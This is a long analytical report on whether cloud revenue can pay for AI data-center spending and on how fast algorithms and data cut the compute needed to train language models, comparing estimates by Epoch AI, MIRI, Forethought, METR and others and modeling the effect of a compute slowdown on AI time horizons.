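payment = *C* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

This gives $104 billion a year for the equipment and $29 billion for the buildings, or $133 billion in total. Since 60 percent of revenue is left after running costs, the companies need revenue of $133 billion ÷ 0.6 = $222 billion a year. If the equipment lasts only four years, its yearly payment rises to $144 billion and the revenue needed rises 29 percent, to $287 billion.

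| Required return | Revenue needed if equipment lasts 6 years | Revenue needed if it lasts 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (only recover the cost) | $147 billion | $210 billion |
| 10% | $222 billion | $287 billion |
| 15% | $266 billion | $331 billion |

With a 10 percent return and a six-year life, the required revenue would rise to $267 billion if running costs were 50 percent instead of 40 percent.

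These amounts are for one year's purchases. If the companies buy another $700 billion of infrastructure the following year, they need another $222 billion of annual revenue.

The expected life of equipment also affects reported profits, because accountants spread its cost over that life as depreciation. In this example, depreciation is $88 billion a year with a six-year life and $126 billion with a four-year life. A company can raise its reported profits by assuming a longer life, but this brings in no cash. AWS has an operating margin of 38.7 percent, while the six-year case requires a margin of only about 20 percent. This comparison is too favorable, because AWS also earns money from older assets and non-AI services, and has barely begun to depreciate its newest equipment.

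The example assumes that equipment earns the same amount every year. If chip rents instead fell by a third a year, as they might after the shortage ends, the first-year revenue needed for a 10 percent return would rise from $222 billion to about $390 billion if the equipment lasts six years, or $425 billion if it lasts four. The fifth and sixth years matter much less than in the example, because the equipment would earn little by then. A fast fall in rents could therefore be worse for owners than a short working life. For now, the shortage is preventing such a fall.

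At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's expansion to 12 gigawatts would cost $456 billion to build. In the example's six-year case, the owners would need about $145 billion a year in rent, or $12 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI already pays close to that rate. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when its capacity averaged about 1.25 gigawatts, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, its compute bill for 2028 could therefore be about three times the $50 billion it has committed for 2026, and more than OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning in August.

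### Is revenue growing fast enough?

The $157 billion increase in annualized cloud revenue can support about $495 billion of new assets if equipment lasts six years, or $380 billion if it lasts four. The four hyperscalers spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but some of that paid for Meta's own services, Amazon's warehouses and data centers that haven't opened. Revenue may therefore be keeping up with spending, but not by a wide margin.

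Optimists expect the next increase to be larger. If all three cloud businesses grow as fast this coming year as they did last year, they will add about $260 billion of annual revenue, more than the $222 billion needed for another $700 billion of assets. Amazon expects AWS to grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Google Cloud's operating margin rose from 24 to 36 percent in a year, so it isn't growing by pricing below cost. *Amazon (Q3 Results)*, by the British broker Hargreaves Lansdown, finds that Amazon's future orders come from a wide mix of customers, not only AI developers.

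Pessimists can point out that Microsoft's backlog of orders stopped growing in the quarter to September. Customers had contracts for $677 billion of future services at the end of that quarter, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, which was 73 percent more than a year earlier but slightly less than the $678 billion at the end of June. New commercial orders were 12 percent lower than a year before, when Microsoft had signed an unusually large Azure contract. One flat quarter is weak evidence of slowing demand, especially as Microsoft can't yet supply everything its customers want. Several more would suggest that customers are using up old commitments faster than they make new ones.

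Investors also disagree about the risk. Aldasoro and colleagues find that private lenders charge AI companies about the same interest rates as other borrowers, while shareholders have priced in exceptional future profits. Either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are expecting too much. Still, PIMCO considers the AI boom easier to finance than the telecom boom of the late 1990s, because today's hyperscalers are much stronger financially.

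More revenue from customers that don't depend on investors or suppliers for money would support the optimists. Microsoft gave some evidence of this in July, when it said that the $50 billion increase in its contracts that quarter came entirely from companies other than the leading US AI developers. The working life of chips should also become clearer soon, because the H100s installed in 2023 will be four years old in 2027. If customers still pay well above the running costs for them after newer chips become easier to get, a six-year life will look realistic.

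## How fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms and data probably cut the training compute needed for a given result by several times each year, but the rate is very uncertain, with central estimates ranging from under 2× to about 60× a year. The rate affects how much a slowdown in compute growth would slow AI progress. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3×, compute accounts for about 60 percent of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. If algorithms improve 10× a year, compute's share is about 40 percent.

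### Two ways to measure the rate

The simpler method tracks the least compute used to reach a fixed capability. A researcher picks a test score, finds the first model that reached it, and then finds each later model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that did. A line fitted to these models over time, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall in the compute needed.

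Comparing two models gives a rough estimate of how fast algorithms improve. In a February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares GPT-3, from May 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025. Both took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Ho converts the gap in scores into a gap in compute, using earlier GPT models to see how MMLU scores rise with compute. This gives algorithmic progress of 2× to 5× a year, or roughly 40× to 4,000× over the five years between the models.

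Such comparisons can give wildly wrong estimates of annual progress when the models came out close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

The other method fits a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

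capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain in capability from more compute, and *b* is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models of the same generation differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. They could then calculate *b* for every other model, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a yearly factor of

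e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This result rests on 12 Llama models. With *k* estimated from Llama 2 alone, the rate is 4× a year, and with *k* estimated from Llama 3.1 alone, it is 20×. If compute adds little capability, more of the improvement must have come from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after counting labor and capital. Any input they fail to count looks like higher productivity.

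Ho and his co-authors also tried other methods on their data. Estimating *k* from all models at once gave about 3× a year, an ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20×, and the least-compute method gave a median of 10×. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so it is hard to tell from past data how much each contributed.

### The main estimates

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who studied how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. The pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2× to 6× a year, also from a 2024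 study.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, applied the least-compute method to models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a median of 16× per year across capability levels. Scher also chose a weight for each level and got a weighted average of nearly 60× per year.

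*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It estimated that methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5× a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated about 3× a year from the falling price of running models.

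The lowest figure, about 1.6× a year, comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model like GPT-2 to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. It averages the efficiency gains over the years since GPT-2 came out in 2019. The training data and model size are fixed, so the gains can't come from better data or a larger model.

| Estimate | Method | Data | Yearly rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
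| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model | 231 language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | about 3× | 1.5–64× after a data update |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model | Test scores and compute, to 2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues | Least compute | Same | 10× | 2–400× |
| MIRI | Least compute | Models from 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | mostly 10–100× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Statistical model | 809 models, late 2022 to early 2025 | about 3.5× | not given as a yearly rate |
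| Gundlach and colleagues | Price at a fixed score | Downloadable models, 2024–2025 | about 3× | 1.5–6.8× on one test |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Contest records | Fixed data and model size, 2019–2026 | 1.6× | none |
| Ho's best guess | Judgment from the literature | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges are not directly comparable, because some are statistical intervals and others show how much the estimate changes with the model family or capability level. Ho gives an 80 percent chance that the true rate is within his range, and says his guess might change from day to day.

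### Catching up and moving ahead

Matching an existing capability is easier than reaching a new one. A later developer knows the result is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on the output of stronger models. Scher measured only progress in matching existing capabilities, which partly explains why his estimate is so high.

One of Scher's examples compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In his full post, he estimates that Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, yet it did better on tests. A tenfold reduction in that time is about 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and costs more to run on the same tests.

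Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked with Ho on the 2025 paper, objected that Scher's result came mainly from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. If the first model to reach a score was trained inefficiently, later ones look unusually efficient. Scher removed both models and still got a median of 16×, although the weighted average fell to 44×. Shah accepted that his explanation was wrong. He still thought the method exaggerates progress, but he forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall 13-fold over the following year, close to Scher's forecast of 20-fold.

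Progress at the frontier is harder to measure, because it requires knowing how well last year's methods would have worked in a larger run than anyone tried at the time. Mertens and colleagues find that the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over their sample among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers. At the frontier, however, they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to training compute.

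That share may be too high. The paper estimates that the compute used to train the best model grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is only 250 times as much. If Epoch is right, better methods must have contributed more at the frontier than the paper suggests.

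Still, the fact that imitating existing models takes less and less compute is poor evidence that leading developers could keep progressing without more compute. If the compute needed to catch up falls 16× a year, a smaller company could match today's best models next year with a sixteenth of the compute, but we can infer little from this about how good the best models will be by then.

### Distillation, reasoning and tests

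In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and so gives a 33-fold gain in efficiency. Training both models took 3 percent more compute than training the teacher alone.

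Whether to include distilled models in an estimate depends on its purpose. Scher includes them because anyone trying to catch up can use existing models. Ho and his co-authors left them out of their main estimate to measure what a frontier training run achieves with its own compute. Including them changed the result only from 6× to about 5×. But developers often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models may have remained in the sample.

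Post-training causes a similar problem. Most published compute figures cover only pre-training, but test scores reflect both stages. If a model uses as much compute in post-training as in pre-training, counting only pre-training makes it look twice as efficient as it is. Scher thinks post-training added less than 10 percent to the compute used for most models in his data, though Grok 4 is an exception. Ho finds too little public information to measure how fast post-training is improving.

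An estimate that covers the switch to reasoning models will be higher than one that ends in 2023, because the switch brought a roughly tenfold saving. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models are as big an improvement on some tests as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A 10× gain spread over two years would multiply each year's rate by about 3.2, but it would not raise the third year's rate unless developers found further improvements.

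Toby Ord's point that test scores exaggerate general progress also applies to estimates of algorithmic progress, and test questions sometimes leak into training data. A new model may therefore match an old one's score with much less compute but perform worse in ordinary use. Ho thinks this should lower the estimates only slightly, because models carry over much of what they learn to other tasks.

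### Differences between developers

Mertens and colleagues find that some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, and that the efficiency of models from the same company could vary by a factor of 41. Yet many statistical estimates of how fast algorithms improve assume that all developers have equally good methods at a given time.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how such differences could distort the 2024 estimate. If developers with better algorithms also collect more data, some of the improvement from their algorithms will look like an effect of the data, so the statistical model will underestimate algorithmic progress. If they instead use less data to save money, the model will underestimate the effect of data and overestimate algorithmic progress.

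In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of algorithmic progress was 45 percent a year. The estimated rate fell to 16.5 percent when better algorithms were paired with larger datasets, and rose to 93 percent when they were paired with smaller ones. Both estimates depend on how different Whitfill chose to make the simulated developers.

He also compares the 2024 paper with controlled experiments that kept algorithms fixed. In the experiments, the benefit of more data was about nine times as strong as in the paper, measured by its exponent in the equation. If selection bias caused the whole difference, the paper would overstate the growth rate of algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine. That applies to the logarithm of the yearly factor. A rate of 2.7× would fall to about 1.1× a year:

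e^(ln 2.7 ÷ 9) ≈ 1.12

Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the experiments and the paper differ in other ways. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the size of the models it studied. Ho still accepts that the criticism could be devastating for his estimate. Estimating the effect of compute within model families such as Llama reduces the problem, because the models in a family share a training recipe, but the result then depends on very few models.

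### How much comes from better data

A rate of 10× a year is hard to explain by better algorithms alone. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' designs have a lot in common. Ho thinks better data explains most of the improvement, and credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for this view.

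Millidge points out that developers once trained on barely filtered web pages, but now select, rewrite or generate text to teach the skills they want. The data supplier Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have billions of dollars in data-related costs. This spending is good evidence that data improves models, but it doesn't show how much compute better data saves. Ho isn't sure better data explains the fast progress, because researchers still find it when they try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

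Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has never trained a language model, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that better learning algorithms have improved compute efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or at most about 30 percent a year. His estimate excludes the Transformer and the correction of one mistake in how developers used it. He credits perhaps 3× to models that use only some of their parameters for each token, less than 1.5× to five smaller changes, and 2× to everything else.

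Byrnes puts other kinds of progress in separate categories. Some methods let models handle much longer texts, and others add abilities such as reasoning. Engineers also make better use of their chips, but utilization can't exceed 100 percent. He thinks the 3× in the 2024 paper comes largely from old inventions that save more compute in larger runs.

Byrnes also disputes a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that algorithms improve about 4× a year, which would compound to a factor of 16,000 over seven years. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, when a developer buys more chips, utilization might fall from 60 to 40 percent until engineers restore it. Calling that recovery a 1.5× algorithmic improvement would be misleading if the growth in compute was already calculated at 60 percent utilization.

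As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years. His rough breakdown is:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimization) × 8 (data) = 600

Excluding the hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9× a year. Data accounts for about 45 percent of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude, more than any other factor. Byrnes chose the factors to fit his account, so the breakdown shows that the account is possible but doesn't confirm it.

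Readers of the post objected that reasoning training does count as efficiency, because a small model that has it can match a much larger one that doesn't. They also objected that Byrnes relied on experiments with only a few of the more than 40 innovations in recent models. After the first comments, he raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5× to 10×. Readers also pointed out that Amodei's 4× was a guess for 2025, not for all seven years. Byrnes replied that Amodei must still believe in a total gain of at least 3,000-fold, which Byrnes finds implausible.

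It may also be impossible to separate data from algorithms completely. Mathematics problems with checkable answers became far more valuable once developers knew how to train reasoning models on them. Developers also use algorithms to filter text, so a better filter improves both the algorithms and the data.

A developer can get new data without buying more chips by commissioning problems from human experts. But synthetic data from a larger model requires someone to have trained that model, so the gains from it would probably shrink if frontier training stopped growing.

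### Falling prices

The price of using a model at a fixed level of capability has also fallen quickly. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model needed to answer a set of test questions by the price per token. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell 5× to 10× a year from April 2024 to October 2025.

Better algorithms are only one reason AI prices fall. Chips also get cheaper, and competition forces companies to accept smaller profits. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download, since many companies can offer the same model and none can charge much above cost. They then divided the yearly fall in price by the yearly improvement in hardware, about 1.3×. This left a fall of 3.2× a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

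This measures how efficiently models run, which can change separately from how efficiently they are trained. A developer might spend more on training to produce a small model that is cheap to use. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason for the 3×. A reader objected that distillation should bring only a one-time gain, after which small models would improve no faster than large ones. Byrnes answered that a better teacher model produces a better small model of the same size, so prices at a fixed capability can keep falling as long as teachers improve.

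Prices per token have fallen even faster. Scher found a median decline of 37× a year, but newer models often use many more tokens for each answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the rate also depends on the level of capability, with prices falling 31× a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and only 1.7× for the lowest.

Cheaper models haven't reduced the total cost of running the tests, which stayed flat or rose because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Demand for compute can also stay flat or rise if customers spend their savings on better answers.

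### Is the rate changing?

No estimate reliably shows algorithmic progress speeding up or slowing down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition halved every 9 months. That is close to the 8.4 months for language models up to 2023, but the interval for image recognition runs from 4 to 25 months, so the rate could have changed a lot without the estimates showing it.

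The table seems to show acceleration, from 3× before 2023 to 6× or more since, but most of the higher estimates include reasoning models or measure catching up. The recent estimates from MMLU-Pro and from prices are still between 3× and 4×. Ho thinks progress may have sped up but isn't sure. Amodei's figures also suggest a rise, from a published estimate of 1.68× in 2020 to his guess of 4× in 2025, but he didn't explain how he got it.

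More compute could have caused some of the faster rise in capabilities since 2024, so that rise isn't a measurement of algorithmic progress. The method Ho and colleagues used to detect such accelerations also falsely detected one in 38 percent of simulations in which progress was steady. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is stronger evidence, because faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but the finding covers only one company and about a year.

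A fall in the rate would be equally hard to see. If the true rate dropped from 6× to 3×, both values would be well within the 1–50× range from the Llama families.

Controlled experiments would show more clearly whether algorithmic progress is slowing. A developer could save its training recipe each year and later rerun the old recipes on current hardware. If reaching a given score took 10²⁴ FLOP with the 2024 recipe, 2 × 10²³ with the 2025 recipe and 5 × 10²² with the 2026 recipe, progress would have slowed from 5× to 4× a year. The developer would need to repeat the comparison at several scores, because the savings may depend on the size of the run. It would also have to count the compute used for post-training and any teacher models, and use new tests that it hadn't tuned any of the recipes for.

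## Do algorithms improve without more compute?

Algorithms and data still improve when training runs stay the same size, but experiments suggest they improve more slowly than the usual estimates of 3× a year or more. A slowdown in compute growth could therefore slow algorithmic progress too. Two possible reasons are that some algorithms save more compute in larger runs and that researchers need compute to find and test new ones.

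### Rebuilding older models

The most direct evidence comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, replaced its parts one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well.

| Modern part | What it does | Compute saved |
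|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Shapes the output of the model's artificial neurons | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding | Tells the model where each token stands in the text | 1.44× |
| Normalization before each step, not after | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.87× |
| Cosine schedule | Changes the size of the corrections during training | under 1.05× |
| AdamW | Calculates the corrections | 1.87× |

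Multiplying the savings from the first four parts gives about 3.4×. But when the team replaced all four at once, the modern version was only 1.33× as efficient as the old one. An old part may work badly in a modern model but much better alongside other old parts, so multiplying the gains claimed for separate inventions can greatly exaggerate progress.

The team then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. To match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 26 times as much.

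The reason is that the Transformer's errors fall faster as compute grows. Researchers measure these errors as loss, and even a perfect model would have some, because nobody can predict text exactly. Gundlach and colleagues set that minimum at 1.9 and fitted a curve to the rest:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × compute^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × compute^(−0.093)

Setting the two equal gives the compute each design needs for the same loss. The Transformer's advantage turns out to be proportional to

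compute^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ compute^0.39

so it grows about 2.4 times with every tenfold increase in compute.

The other change that matters more in larger runs is the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Under the earlier Kaplan rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. Under Chinchilla, it would use about 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data. The two rules work about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but Chinchilla's advantage grows as compute increases beyond that.

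Extending these trends to 2 × 10²³ FLOP gives a total gain of 21,400×. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 846× and the Chinchilla rule for nearly 10×. Together, these two changes make up 91 percent of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. Everything else, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, accounts for about 2.5×.

Algorithms have improved much less for small models. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over a decade may have been 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would bring in the same time.

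### Parallel and diverging lines

On a chart of capability against compute, each algorithm has its own line. A new algorithm's line runs parallel to the old one if it saves the same share of compute in training runs of every size, and diverges from it if it saves a larger share in larger runs.

If the lines are parallel, a developer gets the full benefit of a new algorithm even if its compute stops growing, but if they diverge, part of the benefit comes only as training runs get larger. For example, if researchers had invented nothing after the Transformer but training compute had kept growing 5× a year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would still have grown by about 1.9× a year (5^0.39). That growth would appear as steady algorithmic progress in measurements that use the LSTM as a baseline.

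The table compares this case with one in which researchers find new methods that improve efficiency 1.9× a year at every size. In both cases, effective compute is relative to the LSTM.

| Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute, parallel lines | Growth in effective compute, diverging lines |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 9.3× | 9.3× |
| 2.5× a year | 4.7× | 3.6× |
| None | 1.9× | None |

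The first row is the same in both cases, so past data can't distinguish the two cases if compute grew steadily. They differ only once compute growth slows.

The measured rate also depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which they assume are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. The efficiency of the series rises about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant relative to ordinary Transformers. A fast rate measured against an old algorithm therefore doesn't mean that today's algorithms are still improving.

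### A long extrapolation

These results come from very small training runs. None used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷. The team extrapolated the lines by at least five orders of magnitude to reach the 21,400× figure, so small errors in the slopes would produce very large errors in that figure.

A later version of the paper estimates that the gain up to 2023, at a training compute of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, was 3,360×, about half the 6,930× in the original abstract. If the difference between the two slopes were 25 percent smaller or larger, and the lines still matched the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain would be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers but not large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the extrapolation implies.

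The study only covers inventions up to 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models. It also takes its figures for better data and mixture-of-experts models from other papers. Forethought points to two later estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts, one of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the gain grows with compute. If this is right, the share of progress that depended on larger runs was even higher than Gundlach's team found.

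### Progress at a fixed size

Forethought uses the same results to estimate how much efficiency would have improved if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155× instead of 21,400×, a doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. But almost all of the 155× would have come from replacing the LSTM, which developers could do only once.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a newer experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). It combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public training data from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the 2019 data, while better designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The newest design and data together improved efficiency 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. That is close to the 1.6× a year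 from the NanoGPT speedrun, which also keeps the model small but doesn't allow better data.

These are the best signs that progress doesn't need ever larger training runs. The rate of progress might be higher at frontier developers, which have private methods and buy data from experts. But it might be lower in large runs, because small models have less capacity to waste on bad text and so may gain more from filtering it out. A paper cited by Forethought finds that the benefit of filtering data shrinks as compute grows, until it's best not to filter at all.

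Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts, so it works poorly on a model too small to succeed often enough. Forethought therefore thinks the benefits probably grow with scale, but nobody has measured how much compute reinforcement learning saves at different model sizes.

Larger runs also help researchers find good algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the flaw in the Kaplan rule made little difference until runs became very large, and that finding it took many expensive training runs. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A developer short of compute could therefore miss a useful idea or adopt a bad one.

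### A model with two effects of compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how a compute slowdown would affect the time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon at a 50 percent success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3.

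In the model, the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. If a 1 percent increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ percent, then

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

Growth here is in orders of magnitude a year.

Researchers improve *A* by running experiments, which use experimental compute *E*. New ideas also get harder to find as *A* rises. The model expresses both effects as

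growth of *A* ∝ *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

If *A* grows too quickly, the bottom of the fraction outpaces the top and progress slows. If *A* grows too slowly, progress speeds up. It settles where *A*^β and *E*^λ grow equally fast:

growth of *A* = (λ ÷ β) × growth of *E*

Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate. The two equations then combine into

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

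If γ, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, because both training runs and the experiments that improve algorithms grow more slowly. For example, compute that grows 3.3× a year gains 0.52 orders of magnitude. Half of that is 0.26 orders of magnitude, or 1.8× a year. A horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every 14 months.

### The test and the forecast

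Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 family from Meta and the Qwen 2.5 family from Alibaba. Within each family, the training recipe is roughly constant, and therefore so is *A*. The model predicts that plotting the horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, gives a straight line with the same slope for each family.

They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in 30 data points, after allowing each family and benchmark its own starting level. The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted. Llama's developers had trained every size on the same text, which was too little for the largest model. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95 percent, over about four orders of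 magnitude of compute.

This supports the link between training compute and the horizon, but doesn't test whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. Halving compute growth could have a smaller effect if something else drives algorithmic progress.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. The forecast assumes that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that computation per dollar keeps improving as it has since 2018.

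In the forecast, AI can complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend would predict. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Models reach a given task length later at 80 percent than at 50 percent, so more of the progress has to happen after compute slows. If task length doubles every 14 months instead of every seven, each doubling still needed when the slowdown begins adds seven months to the delay.

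The delays get longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the slight flattening in the test might suggest. In a version of the forecast that assumes this, one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

### What the forecast leaves out

In the main version of the model, only compute limits research, so more or better researchers don't help. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes staff, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6× a year. In that version, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

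That still leaves out the work AI does. With the values they use for OpenAI, research labor would have to grow about 8.4× a year instead of 1.6× to make up for a fall in compute growth from 5× to 2.2×. Hiring couldn't produce that much growth, but AI systems might for a while. Informal polls in which Anthropic employees said AI made them 12 times as productive would seem to support this, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

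The spending plan is also out of date, since OpenAI has raised its plans for 2026 and 2027. More compute in those years should lengthen the horizon sooner. But unless OpenAI has also raised its plan for 2030, growth after 2027 would be slower than in the original projection, and the forecast for 2030 would hardly change.

The biggest problem for Whitfill and colleagues' model is the speed of recent progress. METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or every 109 days on the older set of tasks. The 89-day estimate implies growth of about 17× a year, compared with 3.3× at the earlier pace. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute had grown at nearly the same rate as the horizon. For their model to explain the new pace, research compute would also have had to grow about 17× a year. OpenAI's power capacity grew only about 3× a year from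 2023 to 2025. Because chips became more efficient, its computing capacity grew faster, at an estimated 4× a year in H100-equivalents, but this is still far below 17×. OpenAI's spending on research compute less than doubled in 2025.

Reasoning models could explain much of the difference, because the compute used for reinforcement learning grew much faster than total training compute. Once it can no longer grow faster than the total, the old relationship might return.

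Some of the acceleration may also come from the way METR measures progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models. For AI, tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising the horizon tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it tenfold from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Since o3's horizon in April 2025 was less than two doublings above 30 minutes, the best models probably passed 30 minutes during 2024. This could explain some of the fast growth early in the period, but not fast growth at longer horizons. This finding also means that γ, which Whitfill's model requires to be constant, may vary.

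Progress on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work either. The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the 80 percent horizon on real research tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

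### Better models without larger runs

In 2025, capability rose without much growth in training compute. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks, though training it probably took less compute. This shouldn't have happened if most progress came from using the same algorithms in larger runs. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho argues that better data explains the improvement more easily, though better data could also have a larger effect in larger runs.

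This is good evidence that a developer can improve its models for at least a year without a much larger final training run. It is weaker evidence that a developer can do so without more compute for experiments, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose by about 80 percent that year. OpenAI may have needed those experiments to find the methods that made GPT-5 efficient.

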